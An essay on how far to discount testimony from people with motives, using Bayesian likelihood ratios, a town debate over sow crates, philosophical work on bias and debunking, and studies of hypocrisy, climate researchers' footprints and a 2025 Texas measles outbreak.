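Nobody knows these percentages for a real speaker, but we can estimate roughly what is plausible with a simple model in which each speaker forms an impression of the evidence and makes the claim if the impression is strong enough. If impressions follow a bell curve, the neutral visitor's 60 and 20 percent mean that real distress strengthens his impression by about 1.1 standard deviations. A motive strengthens the impression further, whether or not the distress is real.

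| How much the motive adds (standard deviations) | Makes the claim if true | Makes the claim if false | Likelihood ratio | Listener moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 37% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 1 | 89% | 56% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 2 | 99% | 88% | 1.1 | 53% |

In the experiments that Ditto and colleagues pooled, partisans rated welcome studies about half a standard deviation higher than unwelcome ones. A motive of that size would reduce the listener's final confidence only from 75 to 68 percent. A speaker would need a motive more than three times as strong to be as uninformative as the campaigner. The comparison is loose, because those experiments measured reactions to single studies, and a small bias could add up over ten years of reading. Still, a ratio of 1.2 seems right for someone with an unusually strong motive but too harsh to apply to everyone with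 a stake.

The listener may also be unsure whether a motive is affecting the speaker. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be like the visitor or like the campaigner. He would then make the claim (60 + 90) / 2 = 75 percent of the time if it were true, and (20 + 75) / 2 = 47.5 percent of the time if it were false. The ratio is about 1.6, which raises her confidence in the claim to 61 percent. An unconfirmed suspicion therefore justifies part of the discount that a confirmed one would.

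People with a stake in a question often also know more about it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in his 2019 blog post *Caution On Bias Arguments*, imagines a plumber and a teacher debating a pay cut for teachers. The teacher has more to lose, but may also be better informed. Alexander sees no clear rule for weighing these considerations and expects people to emphasize whichever suits their side.

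The likelihood ratio combines a speaker's bias and knowledge in one measure. Suppose a farmhand who has worked with crated sows for twenty years would say they are fine 95 percent of the time if they were, and 45 percent of the time if they weren't, a ratio of about 2.1. A passer-by with no stake and no knowledge of pigs might say so 50 percent of the time if it were true and 40 percent if it were false, a ratio of 1.25. The listener should give the farmhand's word more weight, even though he is more biased.

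People should also avoid discounting a reason twice for the same bias. Alexander thinks it is fair to point out a surprising bias, such as when the company selling a drug ran the study showing that it works. Ana's neighbors have always known that she eats pork. If they have already allowed for that, a reminder is no reason to trust her less. Learning that her brother manufactures crates would give them a new reason.

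### Ana's word against Ben's

Ben says that crates cause lasting distress, and Ana says they don't. Suppose a listener who knows nothing about the studies starts out thinking distress is 50 percent likely, and treats both Ben and Ana as motivated speakers with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Ben's claim multiplies the odds of distress by 1.2 and Ana's divides them by 1.2, so the listener's estimate is still 50 percent.

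If she discounts only Ben and leaves Ana's ratio at 3, the odds of distress become 1.2 / 3 = 0.4, a probability of about 29 percent. She has moved 21 points toward Ana's view, even though she heard one person on each side. If she discounts only Ana, the probability is about 71 percent. In both cases, the shift comes entirely from her choice of whom to suspect. To justify discounting only one of them, she would need evidence that that person is more biased, and the research comparing opposing sides gives little reason to assume this.

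Discounting every report equally leaves the same side ahead but shrinks its lead. Six of the nine farm visitors in the earlier example reported suffering and three denied it. If each report has a ratio of 3 and the visitors err independently, three reports on each side cancel out and the other three give odds of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96 percent. If each report has a ratio of 1.2, the odds are only about 1.7 to 1, or 63 percent.

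Testimony against the speaker's own interest can be stronger evidence than a neutral speaker's. Suppose a farmer who keeps his sows in crates tells the town that the crates cause lasting distress. He would say this perhaps 20 percent of the time if he knew it was true and perhaps 2 percent of the time if it was false, a ratio of 10. Ana's and Ben's statements cancel out, so the farmer's raises the listener's confidence in the claim from 50 percent to about 91 percent.

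The listener should first check what the farmer's interests are. If the farmer has just paid for open pens and would like the town to ban his competitors' crates, he is testifying in his own favor. The same person can speak for his interest on one point and against it on another. Ben speaks against his interest if he tells the town that very few local farms use crates, because that makes his campaign look less urgent.

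### Arguments that listeners can check

Suppose Ana hands a neighbor a study that found no lasting distress. The neighbor checks the data and estimates that a study like this would report no distress 80 percent of the time if crates were harmless and 30 percent if they weren't. That ratio, about 2.7, raises the neighbor's confidence that crates are harmless from 50 to 73 percent. Ana's diet affects neither estimate, so the neighbor needn't discount a study she has checked.

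The neighbor shouldn't then treat Ana's word as additional evidence. If this study is why Ana believes the crates are harmless, the neighbor would be counting the same evidence twice.

Motive matters again when someone chooses which evidence to show. Suppose researchers have carried out ten studies like Ana's, and she will show her neighbor one that found no distress if any did. If crates are harmless, she is almost certain to find one. If they cause distress, each study still has a 30 percent chance of missing it, so the chance that at least one of the ten misses it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. Ana is therefore only about 1.03 times as likely to have such a study to show if crates are harmless as if they cause distress. Even if the study is flawless and she describes it accurately, her neighbor should barely move from 50 percent.

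The neighbor can fix this by finding the other nine studies. If eight of the ten found no distress, and their errors are independent, together they favor the view that crates are harmless by about 200 to 1. If only three found no distress, they favor the view that crates cause distress by about 340 to 1, though Ana could have presented the same study in either case.

Selection can distort evidence even when every witness is unbiased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, mentions a juror who knows that an attorney will look for experts who support her side. The juror may reasonably discount an expert's testimony because of how the attorney chose him, without suspecting him of bias. If Ben's campaign invites one vet to speak, the town should ask how many vets the campaign approached.

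### Influences on one's own beliefs

The listener's own opinions also have causes, and philosophers disagree about what she should do when she learns of them. A common example comes from G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. An analytic truth, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what the words mean, and a synthetic truth also depends on the facts. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and he was disturbed to think that he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

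In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) defines an irrelevant influence as something that has affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought people could ignore such influences. On his view, if the philosopher G. A. Cohen's reasons are good, Cohen can count himself lucky that his education led him to them.

Vavova answers with a thought experiment. You watch a short video and read some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince you, and you plan to buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw subliminal images in the video that made them read the data in a particular way. Everyone in that half found the data compelling. The experimenters won't reveal which half you were in.

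It would be absurd to reply, "Pet therapy works, and I believe that it works, so luckily I wasn't in that half." There is an even chance that you misread the data, and you can't rule it out by consulting the opinion that the images may have produced. Vavova concludes that people with good independent reason to think they are mistaken about something should revise their confidence accordingly, as far as they can. By "independent" she means that the reason can't rest on the belief in question or on the arguments for it.

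Her principle gives different answers about Cohen depending on the details. If he had thought Harvard just as good a place to study philosophy, he should lose confidence, since one group of students is wrong and it could as easily be his. But if Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction, W. V. Quine, had been charismatic and his Oxford counterpart, A. J. Ayer, had been dull, Cohen could reasonably suspect that Harvard students were more likely than Oxford students to have followed their teacher uncritically, and he could keep his view.

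White thinks that worries like Cohen's are about disagreement, and that Cohen should be troubled because intelligent people who know the same arguments reject his view, or would reject it if such people existed. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed a whole population, people who found out would have reason to doubt their beliefs even though nobody disagreed with them. Her reply seems right. An influence gives someone reason to doubt a belief to the extent that it would have produced the belief even if the belief were false. Disagreement is one way to discover such an influence, but Ben could also discover one by reading about experiments on people with strong commitments.

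Ben therefore has to ask how reliable people in his position usually are, rather than reassure himself by rereading his favorite studies. Thaler's finding that the strongest partisans were the most biased gives him an independent reason to be somewhat less sure of his view, but not to give it up.

Vavova gives no general rule for how much to revise, and one of her cases is hard to accept. She imagines that everything Cohen believes rests on the analytic-synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have nothing left to judge his own reliability by, so she concludes that he needn't revise at all. This seems to let people avoid revising by making one conviction the foundation of all their others. But hardly anyone's beliefs are like that. Ben can set aside everything he thinks about sows and still use what he knows about campaigners in general.

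### Debunking an opponent

Ballantyne uses "debunking" for rejecting what someone tells us by attributing a bias to them, which can make a large difference. Suppose a reader is 75 percent sure that crates cause distress, then learns that Ana, who seems equally well informed, disagrees. If Ana's disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 3 against the claim, the reader's confidence should fall to 50 percent. If attributing a bias to Ana reduces that ratio to 1.2, the reader's confidence falls only to 71 percent, so the reader has an obvious incentive to find Ana biased.

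The easiest way to conclude that Ana is biased is to reason that crates clearly cause distress and she denies it despite having seen the evidence. Ballantyne rejects this argument because it would let anyone dismiss any opponent, including one who knows far more than they do. He accepts a similar argument when the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, as with well-informed members of the Flat Earth Society. But the dispute about crates isn't that one-sided, and few disputes that people care about are.

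The philosopher Richard Fumerton has written that he has more self-knowledge than many other academics and can therefore sometimes discount the disagreement of colleagues he respects. Ballantyne objects that the bias blind spot would make most people think this about themselves, whether or not they were right.

He compares the reader to a pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair her reasoning while leaving her feeling clear-headed. A pilot who knows this shouldn't trust her fuel calculations just because they seem correct to her. She needs an oxygen detector. Likewise, a reader who feels impartial needs evidence besides the feeling, such as a record of having judged studies fairly before she knew their results.

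Ballantyne considers arguments stronger when they identify a specific biasing factor. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. You attend a contest for high-school musicians and think Kirsten clearly played better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming yours is correct, because fathers tend to overrate their children's playing.

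You would have less reason to discount the father's judgment if he were a professional contest judge trained to avoid favoritism. Ballantyne calls this an enlightening factor, one that tends to counteract a bias. He points out that people seldom look for such factors in their opponents, so not having noticed one is weak evidence that none exists. Before discounting what Ana says because she eats pork, a neighbor should ask whether she has, for example, trained as a welfare inspector or supported earlier restrictions on pig farms.

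The neighbor also has to ask whether the same factor applies to her. If she discounts Ben because campaigners see what they hope to see, and she has spent years campaigning against the ban, her argument counts equally against her own judgment. Ballantyne warns that debunking can backfire in this way.

He concludes that people often have too little reason to debunk their opponents and should hold controversial views less confidently. This seems right when the alternative is to dismiss an opponent completely. But the reader can allow for both the possibility that Ana is fully trustworthy and the possibility that she is heavily biased. If the reader thinks these are equally likely, Ana's ratio is about 1.6, and the reader's confidence falls from 75 to about 66 percent.

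### When both sides can make the charge

Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, argues in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) that good reasons to think an opponent is biased can be a powerful reason to discount both his position and his arguments. This goes too far for arguments that others can check, unless the worry is about which arguments he has left out. The review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises the possibility that if Ana and Ben have equal reason to call each other biased, both should become much less confident.

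Kelly replies that it may matter who is actually unbiased. He thinks that, all else being equal, an unbiased person is in a stronger position to resist pressure to give up a belief. He also speculates that someone who sees an issue accurately will tend to judge other people and sources well, and so learn more from them, while someone with a biased view will tend to trust the wrong people, and their view will get worse.

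The reviewer objects with the example of an imaginary man called Truenorth, who has a reliable sense of direction but no evidence that he has it. His friends blindfold him, spin him around and ask him to point north. He gets it right ten times in a row, but nobody tells him the results. The reviewer thinks that Truenorth is no more rational in believing he has found north than someone who guessed correctly, since he has no reason to trust himself. By the same argument, happening to be unbiased would not make Ben more rational than Ana.

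The reviewer seems right about what Truenorth can reasonably believe, but Truenorth's friends are in a better position because they saw the results. If they only required him to point to the correct quarter of the circle, a guesser would have had about one chance in a million of succeeding ten times. Similarly, if Ana and Ben both made predictions before earlier studies of farm animals came out, their neighbors can count how often each was right. A good record is better evidence of reliability than any guess about motives, and a bad record is reason to discount someone's judgment even if they have no motive to be biased.

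Kelly defines objectionable bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. The reviewer objects with the example of a basketball referee who always calls a certain foul on the wrong player, equally often for both teams. This referee departs from the rules systematically but favors nobody, so it seems odd to call him biased. Here too, we shouldn't trust him about that kind of foul, whether or not we call him biased.

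If every suspected influence were enough to defeat a belief, people would have to give up nearly everything they believe. Everyone, including people who make this argument, has an upbringing, friends and interests to protect. Pasnau (2020) sees a growing threat of skepticism here and thinks it is hard to escape. White fears that we invite such skepticism if we demand independent proof that our reasoning is reliable, because we would have to use that same reasoning to supply the proof. He concludes that people must sometimes be entitled to trust their reasoning without independent proof.

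Vavova avoids the problem with a less demanding principle. She holds that people need to revise their beliefs when they have reason to think they are unreliable, but not merely because they can't prove they are reliable. In her example, a friend remarks over coffee that you might both be brains in vats, fed with false experiences. The remark gives you no new reason to believe this. You would have one if the friend confessed to having flipped a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat.

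In a bolder reply to the skeptic, Kelly concedes that we are biased against the idea that we live in an illusion, but says that this bias is not objectionable and that we can still know the idea is false. His reply requires a sense of "bias" that isn't a criticism, and Berker (2025) argues against recognizing one in *Comments on Kelly*. Kelly defends both the distinction between objectionable and unobjectionable bias and the possibility of "biased knowing" in *In Defense of Bias* (2025). The town doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the suspicions about Ana and Ben concern ordinary mistakes that people can look for.

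The town still has evidence even if everyone who speaks about the crates is as biased as the campaigner. If twelve such speakers agree and make their mistakes independently, together they multiply the odds by about 9, as much as two neutral speakers with a likelihood ratio of 3 each.

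## What goes wrong when dissonance is used as an accusation in debate

A listener can give Ana's word less weight without telling her. But if the listener tells her she is only reducing dissonance, she has to respond, and the conversation moves from sows to Ana. People who make this accusation usually point to a gap between what someone says and what she does, and take it as proof that she doesn't believe what she says or believes it only for comfort.

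### From what people do to what they believe

Suppose Ben buys a sausage at the town fair, and a neighbor knows it came from a farm that uses crates. "You say crates are cruel," she tells him, "but you eat the pork, so you don't really believe it."

Ben may believe what he says about crates and have given in to the smell. He may have bought the sausage out of habit, as he has at every fair since he was a boy, or because pork from open pens costs twice as much. He may be only fairly sure that crates cause lasting distress, which could be enough for him to want a ban but not to turn down every sausage. Or the neighbor may have misunderstood him, since someone can want the town to ban crates and see nothing wrong with eating pigs.

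He may also think that his own shopping changes nothing. No farm will replace its crates because one customer stopped buying sausages, but a ban would affect every farm at once. Similarly, someone can vote for a higher tax without sending the government extra money in the meantime. Climate researchers often face this kind of charge. Grist's *People don’t trust hypocritical climate scientists, study finds* reports that when Shahzeen Attari, who studies how people use energy, was giving a talk, an audience member asked whether she had flown there. Researchers often have to fly for their work, and Inside Climate News' *Climate Scientists’ Personal Carbon Footprints Come Under Scrutiny* reports the argument that large cuts in emissions depend on political solutions. A researcher who believes this could fly to a conference to argue for one without being inconsistent.

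We can estimate how much buying the sausage should count against Ben's sincerity. Suppose the neighbor starts out 90 percent sure that Ben believes what he says. She guesses that someone who believed it would buy the sausage 50 percent of the time, and someone who didn't would buy it 80 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 50 / 80, or about 0.63, which lowers her odds from 9:1 to about 5.6:1. She should still be about 85 percent sure that he is sincere.

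Conduct is stronger evidence when acting on a belief would be easy and being wrong would seriously harm the person. Suppose a farmer tells buyers that the well on his land is safe but gives his own children bottled water. Someone who trusted the well might do that 5 percent of the time, and someone who didn't might do it 80 percent. Buyers who were 90 percent sure he was sincere should now be only 36 percent sure. They should also worry about the water, because he knows the well better than they do. Ben's sausage is much weaker evidence about crates, because he won't suffer if he is wrong about the sows.

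A gap between words and conduct may reveal more about how much someone cares than about what they believe. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025) notes that people commonly fall short of the standards by which they judge others, and links such hypocritical blame to weaker motivation to help others. Ben could be certain that crates hurt sows and still not care enough to skip a sausage.

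### Which side of an inconsistency is wrong

Suppose Ana accepts that if crates cause sows lasting distress, buying pork from farms that use them is wrong. Ben argues that crates do cause lasting distress, so buying the pork is wrong. Ana argues that buying the pork isn't wrong, so crates don't cause lasting distress. Logicians call Ben's form of argument modus ponens and Ana's modus tollens, and both are valid.

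*One Man's Modus Ponens* explains that people can respond to a valid argument by rejecting a premise because they think the conclusion is false. So pointing out that Ana's commitments clash doesn't show which one she should give up. She could remove the inconsistency by no longer buying the pork, changing her mind about crates, or deciding that a sow's distress doesn't make the purchase wrong.

To choose between the claims, Ana needs to know which has the best independent support. Her argument that the pigs don't suffer much is weak because it relies on her confidence that buying the pork is fine, and that confidence probably rests partly on the assumption that they don't suffer much. Observations of crated sows don't depend on that assumption, but a critic who only tells her that she is being inconsistent hasn't offered her any.

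People with opposite views can exploit the same inconsistency. A pork company might say Ben's sausage proves crates are fine, and a vegan might say it proves he should stop eating meat.

### Explaining an error before finding one

The writer C. S. Lewis coined the word Bulverism for explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that they are. He published a short essay on it in 1941 and read a longer version to the Socratic Club at Oxford in 1944, according to a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). He named it after Ezekiel Bulver, an imaginary boy who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle together are longer than the third. "Oh you say that because you are a man," his mother replies. Bulver concludes that nobody needs to refute an opponent, since it is enough to assume the opponent is wrong and explain his mistake.

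Carson (1984) recounts in *Evading The Issue* that Lewis took his own examples from the followers of Freud and Marx. A Freudian might say that people admire Elizabeth I because they have a mother complex, and a Marxist that people favor economic freedom because they belong to the class that profits from it. Both explanations could be correct, and Elizabeth could still have been a great queen. Dissonance is just as easy to use this way because nearly everyone has commitments that clash.

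Lewis also compared checking a belief to checking a bank balance. In the extract that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, he imagines that he has done his accounts and thinks he has a large balance. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone else has to work through the sum, and will learn nothing by studying his state of mind. He thought the same was true of all thinking. He is right about arguments that others can check, but a lender who can't see the accounts and has only Lewis's word for the balance should consider whether he tends to be optimistic about money.

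According to Lewis, Bulverists try to show that their opponents' beliefs have causes while their own have reasons. A neighbor who looks for the causes of Ana's beliefs but the reasons for her own will make Ana look worse, whoever is right. The neighbor could instead look for causes on both sides, or for reasons on both sides.

### When a denial counts as proof

Ana can't easily defend herself against the charge. If she says that she has examined her motives and that only the evidence persuaded her, her accuser can reply that dissonance works outside awareness, so she would say this even if dissonance had swayed her. History News Network's *Beware of Kafkatrapping* discusses a more extreme version, in which the accuser treats a person's refusal to admit guilt as confirmation of it. Eric Raymond named this kafkatrapping, after Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities prosecute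 a man without telling him what he is accused of.

The accuser is right that Ana's sincere denial is weak evidence that she isn't rationalizing, but it is equally weak evidence that she is. If she would be just as likely to deny rationalizing whether or not she was doing it, her denial shouldn't change the accuser's mind at all. For a denial to count against her, she would have to be more likely to deny rationalizing when she is doing it than when she isn't. An admission would then count in her favor. Few accusers would accept that, but they can't consistently treat both answers as evidence against her.

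The accusation also makes it harder for Ana to change her mind. Suppose she reads a good criticism of her favorite study and begins to have doubts. Before the accusation, she could have said she had learned something. If she says so now, her neighbors may take it as a confession that she had been deceiving herself about her dinner. If Tavris and Aronson are right that threats to a person's self-image produce the strongest dissonance, the accusation could strengthen the motive it describes.

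### Scott Alexander's objections and exceptions

Scott Alexander's *Caution On Bias Arguments* gives four reasons why accusing people of bias seldom helps. The simplest is that anyone can find a bias on either side of a question. Supporters of colonies on the moon may have watched too much science fiction, and opponents may dislike technology. Alexander points out that critics could call him conservative because he is a well-off straight white man, or liberal because he is a college-educated atheist in San Francisco. Ana's taste for pork gives her a motive to oppose the ban, but a critic could just as easily have noticed her fondness for animals and predicted she would support it.

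People are also quick to see bias against their own side and tend to overlook bias in its favor. Alexander mentions an experiment in which supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians watched the same video, which its makers had tried to keep neutral. Each group thought the video favored the other side.

His third objection is that it can be unclear what bias means or when it is bad. Besides the plumber and the teacher, he imagines King Edward debating with a Jew whether to expel all the Jews from England. The Jew has far more at stake, but it would be terrible to discount his opinion for that reason. Alexander doesn't resolve this, but part of the answer may be that people are debating what to do as well as what is true. The harm that expulsion would do to the Jew is one of the main reasons against it, so it should count in the decision. Similarly, if the crate ban would bankrupt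 a pig farmer, the town should consider his loss when it votes, even though it gives him a motive to deny that the sows are in distress.

Finally, an accusation of bias often leaves the other person with nothing to do. If someone asks Alexander whether he holds an opinion only because of the liberal Jewish milieu he grew up in, he can examine the opinion and find that it still seems right, but he doesn't know what to do next. People generally see bias less readily in themselves than in others, so his further claim that anyone with some self-awareness should already have allowed for their own biases is doubtful. But someone who is told only that they may be biased still doesn't know how large an allowance to make.

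Alexander makes an exception for surprising biases, such as having a brother who manufactures crates, and another for biases that someone has measured. If 90 percent of social scientists were registered Democrats, that would be worth mentioning, because it does more than name a possible influence that the other side could match with one of its own. In the town, a similar fact might be that nine of the ten vets on an advisory panel work for pork producers.

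He also thinks it is fair to mention a bias when people have a less biased source to turn to. He wouldn't know what to do if someone told him that all economists favor capitalism, but if someone objected to a drug company's own trials, he could look for independent trials. The town could likewise replace a pork company's report with a university's.

Private conversations between friends who trust each other are different. Alexander says that if a well-meaning friend suggested he was biased, he would take it seriously. He also strongly encourages people to look for their own biases, because they know more about themselves than strangers do and can act on what they find. He suspects he is biased against communism because many communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads communist books to look for good arguments.

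A stranger who tells Ana at a public meeting that her view is "just cognitive dissonance" will usually meet none of these conditions. She already knows that she eats pork, and nobody has measured how much eating it affects her judgment. Directing her to a study by people with no stake in pork or the campaign would be more useful than the diagnosis.

### Why "everyone is biased" can be a bad excuse

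These objections can also protect people who deserve criticism. Suppose Ben has summarized five studies for the town, and his neighbors discover that he left the results that didn't suit him out of four of the summaries. He can't excuse this by saying that everyone is biased. He misreported the evidence, so his neighbors can trust his summaries less without guessing at his motives.

In Persuasion's *The "Everyone Is Biased" Bias*, the philosopher Dan Williams worries that his own writing has made this mistake. He spent years pointing out the biases of educated liberals who complain about misinformation. He stands by those criticisms, but he came to think that they obscured how much worse some people are, a problem he calls flattening. His main example is Elon Musk, who he says fills his social media platform with lies, half-truths and propaganda. Williams adds that institutions differ too,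 since scientists and newspapers have procedures such as peer review and published corrections, even if they often fail to live up to them.

Alexander makes a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten's *If You Can Be Bad, You Can Also Be Good*. If we can call the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones unusually irrational, other people must be less irrational than he is. We call people kind without requiring perfect kindness, so it is inconsistent to demand perfect objectivity before calling anyone objective. Alexander compares people who say nobody can be free of bias to a runner who is told by a coach to go faster and replies that nothing can exceed the speed of light, which is a real limit but far above the runner's speed.

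Groups such as liberals and conservatives can be about equally biased on average while individuals within them differ greatly. To identify the most biased people, we need evidence of how each person reasons, such as how often they have misquoted a source or refused to correct a mistake. Williams doesn't count Musk's false posts, and a reader who disagreed with Williams's politics could fairly ask for a count.

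Williams also warns against what he calls intellectual defeatism. People can become so absorbed in finding other people's biases that they never take a position themselves, and so never risk being wrong. A neighbor who dismisses Ana's view because she likes pork and Ben's because he is a campaigner may feel wiser than both, but she still has to decide how to vote on the ban.

### Perceived bias and conflict

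*When disagreement gets ugly* (Kennedy and Pronin, 2008) tested whether seeing opponents as biased makes conflicts worse. Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* describes the experiments. Participants read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. Whether her position was moderate or extreme made no significant difference, so participants seem to have judged her bias by how far her position was from their own.

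In another experiment, participants imagined dealing with a US senator who opposed them on a policy they cared about. They read a psychological profile that described the senator as either prone to biased judgment or relatively objective. Nearly everyone preferred to cooperate, for example by listening carefully to the senator's points, but those who read about a biased senator were more willing to compete, such as by attacking the senator's credibility. Participants also saw an opponent who behaved competitively as more biased and felt more inclined to respond aggressively.

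Kennedy and Pronin call this pattern a bias-perception conflict spiral. If Ben thinks Ana is biased, he may attack her credibility, which makes him seem biased to her, so she attacks his. The researchers demonstrated the steps in separate experiments, and the participants who read about the senator only said what they would do. A real argument might end after one step because the opponents are friends or one of them apologizes. But the senator experiment is good evidence that believing an opponent is biased can make people less willing to listen, because the researchers randomly varied the profile.

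### Why people dislike hypocrites

An accusation of dissonance often sounds like an accusation of hypocrisy. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that people dislike hypocrites mainly because hypocrites mislead them. When someone condemns a bad act, listeners infer that he doesn't do it himself, so a hypocrite gains a good reputation he doesn't deserve.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the five experiments. In the first, 619 people read stories about misconduct, such as a student cheating on an exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. In another, participants judged a character who illegally downloaded music more harshly if he condemned the practice than if he falsely denied doing it.

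The most useful result for debate is that participants judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted that they sometimes did it, no more harshly than characters who did the same thing and said nothing against it. Admitting to an unrelated offense didn't help, presumably because it didn't correct the false impression. Ben might therefore avoid much of the resentment by telling the town that he still eats a sausage now and then. But *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (2023) reports six studies, with 3,545 participants, in which people who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and behaved accordingly, could be penalized more socially than hypocrites who condemned all lying. Admitting a failure to live up to a standard may be safer than admitting that one's standard has exceptions.

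Listeners may also have their own motives for noticing hypocrisy. In *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* (Pillow, Hale and colleagues, 2023), 237 students rated six people they knew. When students felt that someone rejected them, controlled them or acted superior, they tended to see that person as more hypocritical and to find the person's arguments easier to dismiss. The study was correlational, so it can't show that feeling threatened caused students to see hypocrisy. People who look down on others may in fact be hypocrites more often. Still, the finding gives the neighbor at the fair a reason to ask whether she would have mentioned the sausage if Ben had been campaigning for something she liked.

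### A climate researcher's energy bill

Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, tested whether a speaker's conduct makes people reject a proposal, which the experiments above did not measure. The 3,646 American participants read about a leading climate researcher who urged his audience to save energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. He had a modest home and efficient appliances in one version, and a large home with a high energy bill in the other.

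On a scale from -1 to 1, his credibility averaged 0.51 in the first version and 0.07 in the second. The drop overstates the loss of trust, because one of the six statements used to calculate the score was that his behavior matched his advice, and disagreeing with it only showed that a participant had understood the story.

Support for his policy fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the policies. For renewable energy, it fell by 0.07 points, which could easily be chance. The reported margins of error imply an effect of roughly d = 0.2 for the other five. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random person who read about the modest home would support the policy more than a random person who read about the large one about 56 percent of the time. Most participants seem to have kept the man's energy bill largely separate from the merits of a carbon tax.

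Attari and colleagues also found that people who thought the researcher credible were far more likely to support the tax. Of the 34 with the lowest opinions of him, 26 opposed it, while 69 of the 81 with the highest opinions supported it. Attari's team thinks his credibility influenced support. But participants gave their view of the policy before they rated the researcher, so some may have rated him lower because they disliked the tax.

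People seemed to make some allowance for circumstances. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) reports that in an earlier survey experiment by the same team, with about 3,000 Americans, participants minded high energy use at home more than travel, perhaps because flying seemed like part of the job. In a further experiment, 1,772 people found a researcher who had once wasted energy but had since changed his habits about as credible as one with a small carbon footprint, so they apparently cared more about his current conduct than his past.

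Someone who wants to persuade the town should therefore expect questions about what they eat. The answers may help people judge whether the advice is practical. If Ben keeps failing to give up crate pork, the town can reasonably suspect that giving it up is hard. That might be a reason to prefer a ban over asking shoppers to stop buying it.

### A measles outbreak in Texas

Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, applied the dissonance label to Mennonites in a commentary on a 2025 measles outbreak. The outbreak spread from Seminole, a small West Texas town where many Mennonites live. It sickened at least 762 Texans, put 99 in the hospital and killed two Mennonite children. The project says that the outbreak confirmed health officials' warnings, yet the Mennonites hardened their views against vaccines. It compares them to the group that waited for a flood, and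 calls the case about as clear an example of cognitive dissonance as anyone could imagine.

The Mennonites who rejected the measles vaccine made a serious mistake. Two doses are 97 percent effective, and measles killed 400 to 500 American children a year before there was a vaccine. But dissonance explains the mistake only if the outbreak conflicted with what they believed and they hardened their views to relieve the discomfort.

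The commentary relies on an article by The Texas Tribune (2025), which interviewed Anita Froese, a Mennonite mother of three. She thought measles was about as serious as flu and preferred that her children catch it and become immune. All three caught it and recovered. This was roughly what she had expected, so it may not have conflicted with her belief at all.

She concluded too much from the recovery of three children. Two deaths among 762 known cases is one in 381, and at that rate three children with measles would all survive about 99 percent of the time. Her family's recovery was therefore almost certain whether or not measles was dangerous enough to justify vaccination, so it was almost no evidence either way. People make this kind of error about all sorts of things without any motive.

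The two deaths are better evidence for the commentary's explanation. Some Mennonites believed that the girls had died of other conditions or because of negligent hospitals, which could be a way of avoiding a painful conclusion. One girl's father still distrusted the vaccine after her death, according to Anabaptist World's *Texas measles outbreak draws attention to traditionalist Mennonite community*. Any parent would find it terrible to conclude that a vaccine could have saved their child, so he had a very strong motive to think otherwise. But people who already distrusted doctors would probably also doubt a doctor's account of the death of a stranger's child. The father also spoke of God's will, which he probably believed in before his daughter died.

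Other explanations fit what people said. Froese had stopped vaccinating years earlier, after hearing that vaccines had badly injured children of people she knew. Mennonites in Seminole had resented official pressure during the COVID-19 pandemic, and their ancestors had repeatedly moved to escape governments. The Texas Tribune described in March 2025 the principle that families, not outsiders, make such decisions. The distrust isn't a religious doctrine. According to a scholar cited in Religion News Service's *Who are the Mennonites in a Texas community where measles is spreading* (2025), Mennonites have no teaching against immunization. But the distrust predates the outbreak, and nearly 14 percent of schoolchildren in the county had skipped a required vaccine in the previous school year.

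It is also unclear how far views hardened. Froese and others said they were no more likely to vaccinate than before, which describes unchanged views. They did say they trusted officials less, and Froese felt surer that her community could cope with disease without official help. But nobody measured opinions before and after, and some families did get vaccinated during the outbreak. Those who lost trust said it was because outsiders had blamed them for the outbreak and even told them to leave the country. This resembles Kennedy and Pronin's spiral, though a few interviews can't establish the cause.

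The commentary ends by predicting more evidence of dissonance if someone tells a person in a MAGA cap that President Trump is a buffoon, or tells a person in a "No Kings" shirt that he isn't. The prediction treats both sides alike, but it makes the label much too easy to apply, because almost everyone resists when a stranger contradicts their politics, including people with excellent reasons for their views.

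Wesley Friesen, a Mennonite nurse at the hospital in Seminole, thought health officials had sounded as if they were giving orders. He suggested explaining how vaccines work and inviting questions. A health worker could ask Froese what she had heard about the injured children and whether anyone had seen their medical records. Her answers would give them something to look into together, whether or not she was reducing dissonance.

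### Ana and Ben try again

At the town meeting, Ben tells Ana, "You only believe that because you like bacon. It's cognitive dissonance." Ana replies that he only believes the opposite because he has wasted ten years on it. Their neighbors take sides, and nobody discusses the sows for the rest of the evening.

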